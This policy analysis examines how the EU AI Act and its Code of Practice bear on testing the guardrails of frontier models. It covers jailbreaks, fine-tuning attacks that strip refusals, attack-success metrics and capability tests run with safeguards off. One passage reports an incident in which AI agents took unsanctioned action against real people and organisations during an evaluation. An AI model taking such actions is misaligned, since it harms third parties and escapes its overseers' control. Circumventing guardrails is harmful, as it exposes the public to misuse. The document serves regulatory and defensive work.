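# Guardrail evaluations under the EU AI Act and related standards for general-purpose AI

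## Guardrails, how they are tested, and whom the EU rules bind

Guardrails are the measures that keep an artificial intelligence (AI) model from giving harmful help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Guardrail evaluations test how well those measures work, including against people who set out to defeat them. In the European Union, both fall under the AI Act, a regulation published in July 2024, and in particular under its chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the companies that provide these models.

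The Act sets binding duties, and providers can choose to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) to show that they comply. A harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, would give any provider that followed it a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The most relevant text below the Act is therefore the Code's chapter on safety and security. When the chapter was released, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

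### A harmful request in a deployed system

Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help to break into a particular company's computer network. Several guardrails may prevent them from getting a useful answer, and these act at different moments.

The earliest guardrail is staged access. A provider may limit its strongest cyber features to customers it has vetted, such as security firms, so anonymous accounts cannot use them. If an account has access, its messages go through an input filter. This is usually a smaller model, called a classifier, that scores each request for signs of a forbidden subject and blocks any above a set score.

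A request that passes the filter reaches the main model. During training, the developer will have rewarded the model for declining requests of this kind, in the hope that it will also refuse them in use. This trained refusal is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, with no separate software to enforce it, and like other learned tendencies it can fail on inputs unlike those in training. If the model starts to answer, an output filter can check the text as the model writes it and cut it off. Output filters are useful because a dangerous answer is often easier to recognise than an innocently worded request.

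Account monitoring looks for patterns of use over days or weeks. One question about network security is little evidence of misuse, since students and system administrators often ask such questions. A few hundred about the same company suggest a possible attack, and a provider that spots the pattern can suspend the account. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists much the same measures for the Code: filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access, plus safeguards on downstream tools and secure environments for deployment.

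Only the trained refusal is inside the model. The other guardrails, including the filters and monitoring, run on the provider's servers, so they are not included when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the provider has published. The refusal remains in the downloaded model, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken it with further training, which is known as a fine-tuning attack. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, monitoring, classifiers and user limits depend on control over access to the model, so they cannot reliably carry over to open-weight models.

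The layers also complicate testing, because a result means little unless the tester states which ones were switched on. A tester who gets past the refusal on a version of the model without filters has not shown that the public chatbot would give the same answer. If the input filter stops every attempt, the tester learns nothing about the model's refusal, which may be the only safeguard left if the filter later fails.

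### Testing what a model can do, and testing what stops it

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers usually reduce or remove the model's guardrails for it, because if the model refuses a task, they cannot tell whether it was able to do it. A guardrail evaluation measures how well the guardrails prevent people from misusing the model's capabilities. The two evaluations need different set-ups, and a good score on one cannot replace a score on the other.

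The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests both the capabilities of AI models and their safeguards. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as including benchmarks, simulated attacks and an assessment of safeguards. AISI's best-known recent result, however, concerns only capabilities.

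On 1 December 2026 the institute published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest cyber range (a practice network for attack exercises) to date. The designers gave it strong security controls and did not deliberately plant a way in. Each model started with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, and Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took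 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it is no evidence about their guardrails, because the testers had turned the cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results therefore do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. The tests don't show whether the public version would have refused the task, or how much work a determined attacker would have needed to get round a refusal. A typical run also lasted most of a day and, according to Zorz, used 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). That would give account monitoring a good deal of activity to detect, but the tests don't show whether it would have detected it.

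Even as a measure of capability, the result has limits. Zorz lists several conditions that made the attack easier: the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to alarms, one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. But the institute thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is arguably the more pressing question for a chatbot sold to the public.

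Testing with guardrails off carries its own risk. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. The investigation found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

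A capability result does show how much depends on the guardrails. If a model could not break into the network even with every safeguard off, an unreliable filter would matter little, at least for that danger. Once it succeeds 12 times out of 12, the guardrails are most of what keeps the public from using that capability. OpenAI's procedure follows this logic. When the company could not rule out that an upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework, it scaled up robustness testing of its safeguards and security controls.

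### The basic measures

The most common measure in guardrail evaluations is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the guardrails. If testers make 500 attempts and 10 produce the forbidden help, the rate is 2%. This figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on which requests the testers chose, how skilled their attempts were and who decided whether an answer was harmful enough to count.

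Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises the figure, but a request that the model refuses very consistently will keep failing, which lowers it. Still, the gap between 2% and 64% shows why a per-attempt rate can make a guardrail look stronger than it is. In The Decoder's report on open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, but simply trying again was enough to get past the refusal.

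A second measure is expert time, the hours of skilled work that testers need to find a jailbreak (an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent). Testers are often most interested in a jailbreak that works across a range of harmful requests, because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new one for each request. Expert time is closer than a success rate to the effort a real attacker would need. Testers also need to state the conditions behind this measure, because a specialist with inside knowledge of the filters will be faster than one without it. If the testers stop after 40 hours without finding a jailbreak, the result is "more than 40 hours", and it applies only to those testers using the techniques available that month. A jailbreak has to be discovered only once, and if it then spreads, people with no expertise can use it until the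 provider closes the gap.

Neither figure means much without the rate of wrongful refusal, which is the share of harmless requests that the guardrails block. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Wrongful refusal is an acute problem in cybersecurity because defenders need to ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The rarer misuse is, the larger the share of blocked requests that are harmless. In a hypothetical case where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones out of a million. About 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. The provider will be under pressure to loosen the filter, which would let more attacks through. A low attack success rate therefore deserves some suspicion if it is reported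 without the refusal rate of the same version under the same settings. Staged access partly addresses this problem by letting a provider relax the filter for vetted defenders and keep it strict for everyone else.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the product that someone builds around it, with an interface, filters, tools and perhaps a search engine. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is a model, and a chatbot or coding assistant that runs on it is a system. The European Parliament's briefing explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

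Most guardrails belong to the AI system rather than the model, which makes the line between the two awkward to apply to them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the official text of the Code's safety chapter, covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems. Even so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, providers that have signed the Code must also monitor any of their own systems that incorporate the model, and must repeat their full risk assessment when the way the model is integrated into systems changes substantially. A provider could hardly assess its model's risk honestly without considering the filters it places in front of the model, or the absence of those filters from someone else's product.

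*Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reproduces the definition of a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is vague, so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. There can be exceptions in both directions, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

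The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through downloads, cloud services or a programming interface. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a person who does this and republishes the model will normally not become a provider under this part of the Act. In practice, the original developer still has to anticipate such attacks.

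The Act's most demanding duties, including adversarial testing, apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission reads as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

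A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission's FAQ leaves room for several kinds of argument but spells out only one, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Good guardrails do not make a model less capable, so they seem a weak ground for leaving the class. Publishing the parameters does not help either, because the Act's exemption from some paperwork for many open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk.

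The number of providers subject to the systemic-risk duties is changing. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed there would be only about 5 to 15, according to a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which also cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite calls from experts and EU governments. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the threshold stays the same, duties designed for a handful of very large laboratories will also apply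 to companies with much smaller safety teams.

### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

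Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, adds that a modified version gets the same delay if both it and the original were on the market before August 2025, and that neither gets a delay if both came later. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has no grace period.

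## The view that EU law already requires guardrail testing

On one view, the EU does not need a new rule on guardrail testing because existing texts already contain one. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models adversarially and reduce their risks. Signatories to the Code also commit, much more explicitly, to testing whether guardrails hold under attack. The argument is therefore strongest for providers that have signed the Code. For other providers, it depends on how broadly one interprets a few phrases of the Act.

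### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Point (a), as reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It also requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate those risks, including their sources. The other two points cover serious-incident reporting and cybersecurity.

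Adversarial testing is therefore compulsory, but Article 55 does not define it. The term could mean attacking a model's guardrails to see whether they hold, or pushing a model to reveal dangerous behaviour, as in a capability evaluation. A provider that ran only the second kind of test could try to argue that it had complied with point (a).

The stated purpose of the testing makes it harder for a provider to argue that a capability evaluation is enough. Testing must help mitigate risks as well as identify them, and a capability evaluation does not test the mitigation. But the provider could reply that a capability evaluation still helps with mitigation, because it shows which dangers need a guardrail. The wording supports the view that guardrail testing is required, but does not settle the question.

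Point (b) gives the view better support. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the Act, notes that the Act treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For deliberate misuse, a very simple estimate of how often harm will occur is:

expected harmful events = serious attempts × share that get past the guardrails × share of those that lead to harm

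Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and one in 100 of the attempts that get past the guardrails causes harm. If the guardrails fail 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.1 harmful events a year, or one a decade. If they fail half the time, the estimate is five a year. A provider cannot determine from capability tests which estimate is closer to the truth, so if it relies on its guardrails to keep the risk low, it cannot assess that risk properly without testing them.

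Point (b) implies only a conditional duty to test guardrails, which grows with the provider's reliance on them. A provider could assume that its guardrails always fail and show that the risk would still be acceptable, for instance because the model cannot do much harm. It would then have no reason under point (b) to test them.

### What the recitals and Annex XI add

Two of the Act's recitals are relevant to whether it requires guardrail testing. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but cannot create duties on their own.

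Recital 114 of the AI Act gives more detail than Article 55 on when providers should evaluate their models. It calls for the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so a provider should test a model before releasing it. It also calls for continuous mitigation after release, which supports repeating the tests, since a guardrail that worked at release may fail later.

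Recital 114 also supports a broader reading of Article 55, which refers to adversarial testing "of the model". Read narrowly, that phrase would cover trained refusals but not filters or account monitoring. But according to the recital, the obligations apply whether the provider offers the model alone or as part of an AI system or product. If they still apply when the model is part of a chatbot, there seems little reason for testers to ignore the chatbot's filters.

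Recital 115 of the AI Act comes closest to mentioning jailbreaks. It lists "circumvention of safety measures", a fair description of a jailbreak, among the matters that providers should "duly consider". However, the phrase is in a sentence about cybersecurity protection, and the protections the recital then suggests are mostly for model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. It therefore supports the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) more directly than the testing duty in Article 55(1)(a). The sentence does cover risks from "malicious use", so lawmakers probably had more in mind than intruders on a company's servers. They knew circumvention was a problem, but the recital doesn't show that they required anyone to test for it.

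Whether circumvention is a security or a safety issue matters for open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, treats the two separately. Commitment 6, on security, covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, and it stops applying once the provider publishes the model's parameters. Commitment 5, on safety, covers jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks and has no such cut-off. If circumvention were purely a security issue, a provider could treat the problem as closed once it published the parameters, even though anyone could then start removing the guardrails.

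Section 2 of Annex XI to the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies in detail in their technical documentation, including the results, criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*). "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's architecture, adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, and their arrangements for adversarial testing. Models acquire their trained refusals through alignment and fine-tuning, and a description of the architecture would show where any filters are.

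The annex probably says "where applicable" because some of the items, such as external testing or a surrounding software system, will not exist for every model. Reading the words as making adversarial testing optional is hard to reconcile with Article 55(1)(a), which requires the provider to conduct and document such testing for every model in this class. The annex leaves the choice of metrics to the provider. It must disclose how it measured its model, but it does not have to use an attack success rate or reach any particular figure.

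### From a weak guardrail to a release decision

The Code's term for guardrails, "safety mitigations", also covers measures such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. To see what the Code requires, suppose that a provider has signed it and that its new model can break into a well-defended company network.

The provider starts by identifying the risks. Every signatory must consider four: large-scale cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The provider then looks for possible sources of each risk. Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as one, alongside factors such as the model's access to tools and its number of users. This links the Code to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate the sources of systemic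 risks as well as the risks themselves.

Measure 5.1 requires the provider to put appropriate guardrails in place, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces an open-ended list of minimum requirements, so a guardrail must be sufficiently robust to be appropriate.

How much robustness is enough depends on the commitment's aim, which is to keep systemic risks acceptable, and on how the provider releases the model. Jailbreaks may be the main concern if the model runs only on the provider's own servers. A provider that publishes the parameters has to expect fine-tuning attacks and cannot rely on its filters.

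Measure 5.1 concerns the quality of the guardrails, while Appendix 3.3 contains the duty to test them and is the most direct support for this view in either text. Signatories "will ensure that the model evaluations assess the effectiveness of their safety mitigations", and the assessment must cover adversarial pressure. They must use techniques that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use it too.

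The provider must consider to what extent its guardrails work as planned, to what extent anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Testers could check whether an input filter works as planned by running it on a set of harmful requests. They would also need to attack the filter themselves and look for jailbreaks already in circulation to find out whether people can get past it. Future effectiveness is harder to test because it depends partly on techniques that attackers haven't invented yet. The provider may have to estimate it from how long its earlier guardrails lasted.

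The amount of testing depends on how far the provider's case for release relies on particular guardrails. The provider in the example cannot argue that its model is harmless, so it relies on them heavily, and Appendix 3.3 calls for broad and deep tests. A provider whose model could not break into the network would need much less testing. The Code thus makes explicit the conditional duty that can be inferred from Article 55(1)(b). A signatory must run these tests as part of the full risk assessment it completes before placing a model on the market, subject to exemptions for models similar to ones it has already found safe.

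The Code does not specify how strong the adversarial pressure should be. Appendix 3.2 gives a little guidance, since it requires evaluators who draw out a model's abilities to at least match the skills of the potential misusers in the provider's own risk scenarios. It would be natural to apply the same standard to attacks on guardrails.

The Code is much more specific about the theft of model parameters. The non-state attackers whom signatories must plan for are roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months to work, a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place. The Code has no comparable description of someone trying to jailbreak a model. Two signatories could therefore test against very different attackers and both say that they had applied adversarial pressure.

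The provider must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", later gains in capability, and evaluations that underestimated the model. Suppose the provider accepts the risk only if a skilled attacker would need at least 100 hours to find a jailbreak that works across many cyber requests, and adds a 50% margin. If testers find one after 120 hours, the guardrails meet the basic criterion but fall short of the 150 hours required with the margin.

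Those figures are invented, and the Code leaves both the criterion and the margin to the provider. Once signatories have set these, they may proceed under Measure 4.2 only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its mitigations and assess it again. For a model as capable as the one in the example, a failed guardrail test could be enough to stop the release.

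### What reaches the AI Office

A signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must compare the systemic risks with mitigations in place to those with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. By reporting both estimates, the signatory in effect claims that the mitigations account for the difference. If the provider in the example reports a high risk for the elicited model and a low one for the protected model, the AI Office can ask what evidence supports that difference, and a capability evaluation supports only the estimate for the elicited model.

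The report must also describe every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are. Since Measure 5.1 includes robustness, merely listing filters and refusals would not be enough. For the relevant evaluations, the provider must report all results, the tasks, the scoring method and how scores compare across versions of the model. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is few, but random selection prevents a provider from showing only its most convincing refusals.

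A provider may not leave details of successful attacks out of its report just because others could copy the attacks. Signatories must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires some. Article 55(3) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to what the authorities receive.

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the risks of the release are acceptable and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition might be the publication of a jailbreak that works across many cyber requests. If a listed condition occurs, that is a ground for updating the report under Measure 7.6.

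Other grounds for an update include a material change in the model's capabilities or in how systems use it, a serious incident or near miss, and developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A new attack technique that defeats guardrails the provider had reported as sound would probably count as such a development, even if the model had not changed. If a guardrail failure contributes to a serious incident, Measure 9.2 also requires the provider to report the inputs used and any circumvention of its mitigations.

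If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 but not the documentation under Measure 7.3. For about three weeks after a release, the AI Office could therefore have the signatory's claim that its guardrails are good enough but not the test results supporting it.

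A second gap is in the six-monthly updates that signatories must provide for their most capable models. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what its set-up allows) have not changed. But guardrails can weaken without any such change, because attackers improve. The provider would still have to update its report if it had reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer held, but this depends on someone noticing that the guardrails have weakened.

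### How the wording changed between drafts

This requirement took shape in the drafts of the Code. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The law news site Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the first draft called for continuous evaluations, including adversarial testing, to identify vulnerabilities.

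The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already contained several parts of the final text. It listed the "potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that could influence systemic risk. Providers were to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations, and to describe the conditions under which they expected the mitigations to fail. The draft's measure on safety margins in evaluations covered weak elicitation, improvements after deployment and general uncertainty, but did not mention people circumventing the guardrails.

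The second draft also proposed numerical targets, known as key performance indicators. One was for providers to compare risk with and without mitigations for 100% of the systemic risks they had identified. Another was for evaluators to reproduce half of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risk tier. These assessment and reporting targets measured how thoroughly a provider had worked, without capping the share of attacks that could succeed.

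The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, and its chairs told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version. Its commitment on risk analysis required signatories to consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of mitigations whenever they implemented them. The final Code requires signatories to ensure that evaluations assess effectiveness, specifically under jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and that the safety margin allows for circumvention. A duty to "assess" is firmer than a duty to "consider", but the change may be smaller than it looks, because the third draft placed its detailed measures in separate documents, whereas Appendix 3.3 of the final Code is itself a detailed provision.

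This history gives the view moderate support. The drafters were concerned about removable guardrails from at least December 2024, and the final text is specific about attacks on them. But they also removed the Code's numerical targets, so it would be hard to argue that the final text implies a pass mark.

### The contrast with Article 15

The Act expressly requires robustness in Article 15, but that article applies to high-risk AI systems. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

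Researchers have read this as a requirement for working guardrails. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) says Article 15(5) explicitly requires protection from adversarial attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when users or third parties try to bypass its safeguards. However, Article 15(5) may not cover ordinary jailbreaks, since a customer who logs in to a chatbot and tricks it is arguably not an unauthorised third party.

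Lawmakers wrote an explicit robustness requirement for high-risk systems. In Article 55 they required testing, mitigation and cybersecurity, but did not use the word "robustness". One could conclude that they left it out on purpose, which would count against the view that Article 55 requires guardrail testing. *Developing Assurance Cases*, which appeared before the first draft of the Code, described the Act's obligations for companies that only develop language models as largely limited to factsheets, with additional requirements for models with systemic risk.

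The objection is serious for the claim that Article 55 requires a particular level of robustness, but less so for the claim that it requires testing. Article 15 covers how a product must perform, while Article 55 covers what a provider must do to find and reduce risks, which normally includes checking the guardrails. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* interprets robustness and cybersecurity in both articles as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, though it also finds legal difficulties in each.

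Article 15 does not solve the problem of measurement either, because, as *Lost in Vagueness* points out, it sets general objectives without metrics or acceptable thresholds. Providers must declare a high-risk system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare its level of robustness. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The duties in Article 55, though less explicit, have applied since August 2025, while those in Article 15 were due to apply later and the EU has since postponed them further.

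### Which duties are explicit

The strength of the case differs from one duty to the next.

| Duty | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model adversarially | Explicit: Article 55(1)(a) | Explicit for guardrails: Appendix 3.3 |
| Mitigate systemic risks | Explicit: Article 55(1)(b) | Explicit: Commitment 5 |
| Make guardrails robust against attack | Inferred from Article 55(1)(b) and Recital 115 | Explicit: Measure 5.1 |
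| Test whether guardrails hold under attack | Inferred from Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Explicit: Appendix 3.3 |
| Report the limitations of guardrails | Inferred from Annex XI | Explicit: Measure 7.3 |
| Reach a numerical pass mark | None | None |

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a July 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, describes the Code as turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. This is accurate for procedure, because a signatory that released a highly capable model without testing its guardrails under attack would break its commitments under the Code, unless an exemption applied.

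It is less clear that the Code settles what the Act means. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues cite Article 55(1) as a legal basis for the commitments on risk assessment, so they evidently thought that the Code's detail fitted within that article. But they also state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. More importantly, the Code describes one way to comply, and an approach without guardrail testing might also be adequate. A non-signatory could therefore accept everything in Appendix 3.3 as good practice and still deny that the Act requires it.

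Neither text sets a numerical threshold for guardrails. The Code gives figures for a would-be thief's budget, the number of random samples in a Model Report and how many days late a report may be. It doesn't specify an acceptable attack success rate, the hours of expert work a guardrail should withstand or the share of harmless requests it may block. One provider's filter might let through 1% of attacks and another's 10%, and both providers could describe their guardrails as "sufficiently robust". The AI Office would have to judge each claim by the model's capabilities, the attackers the provider tested against and the safety margin it chose.

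## The view that providers may show safety by other means

On a more flexible reading, the AI Act requires providers to find and reduce systemic risks but lets them choose the method. A company with a better method than the Code's, or with a model too weak to need strong guardrails, should then be free to show in its own way that its model is safe.

The Act's wording supports this view. Article 55 does not mention guardrails, and its second paragraph, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Lawmakers evidently expected some providers to take this route.

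In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool and describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with part of the Act. Adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues put it, so a signatory could carry out every measure and still fall short of the Act.

However, Article 55(2) offers an alternative only to the Code, so the duties in Article 55(1) still apply. A provider may propose a different way of assessing whether its risks are under control, but it must still make that assessment and demonstrate that its means are adequate. The Act does not define "adequate", so a provider cannot be sure in advance what the Commission will accept.

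A 2026 amendment to the Act slightly strengthened the case for flexibility by removing the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". That power might have extended the Code's influence to companies that never signed it. The clause still appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy that combines old and new wording, but not in the amended text in *Article 56*.

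### What signing changes

In practice, signing the Code mostly affects how the AI Office supervises a provider. According to the European Commission's FAQ, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Other providers must report the measures they have taken and explain how these ensure compliance. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

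The FAQ suggests that a non-signatory could explain itself through a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the Code. For the Code's provision on testing guardrails under attack, the company would have to show that it does the same, describe an equivalent or admit that it has none. The Code would then shape the discussion even with a company that had rejected it. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives a similar account of the AI Office's first information requests, saying that the office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

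A defender of flexibility could fairly argue that the gap analysis is only an example and that an FAQ cannot add duties to the Act. But a provider that refuses the comparison would still have to persuade the Commission by other means, without the most obvious standard to measure against.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories as of September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. The list does not include Meta or the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

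The total overstates how many companies have to test guardrails under the Code, since the safety chapter matters only for models with systemic risk. Providers without such a model can also sign the chapter, and the Commission expects those that do to specify which of their models it will cover. A provider may withdraw its signature at any time, and if the AI Office updates the Code, each signatory can decide whether to sign the new version.

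Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, objected to legal uncertainties for developers and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also said the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

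The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This does not fully answer Kaplan, because a code that demanded more than the law would also be adequate. But in the quoted statement, Kaplan does not name guardrail testing among the measures he considers excessive, so Meta's refusal is weak evidence that it objects to such tests.

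Elon Musk's AI company xAI signed the Code's safety chapter but rejected the other two. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must therefore show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, but its commitments on guardrails are the same as OpenAI's or Google's.

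### The flexibility inside the Code

A provider can follow the Code and still avoid unnecessary tests. Article 56 of the Act calls for risk measures in codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. The safety chapter repeats this principle in its recitals. It also allows signatories to use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. For example, if a model fails every elementary network security task, a simple benchmark may be enough to show that it could not run a sophisticated attack.

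The recitals also endorse "alternative means" that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, but how far this extends is less clear. For protection against theft, the chapter expressly allows signatories to replace listed security measures with others that meet the same objective. Its provision on testing guardrails has no such clause, though it leaves the choice of state-of-the-art technique open. A signatory may therefore devise a better test of whether its filters hold under attack, but it must test them in some way if its case for release relies on them.

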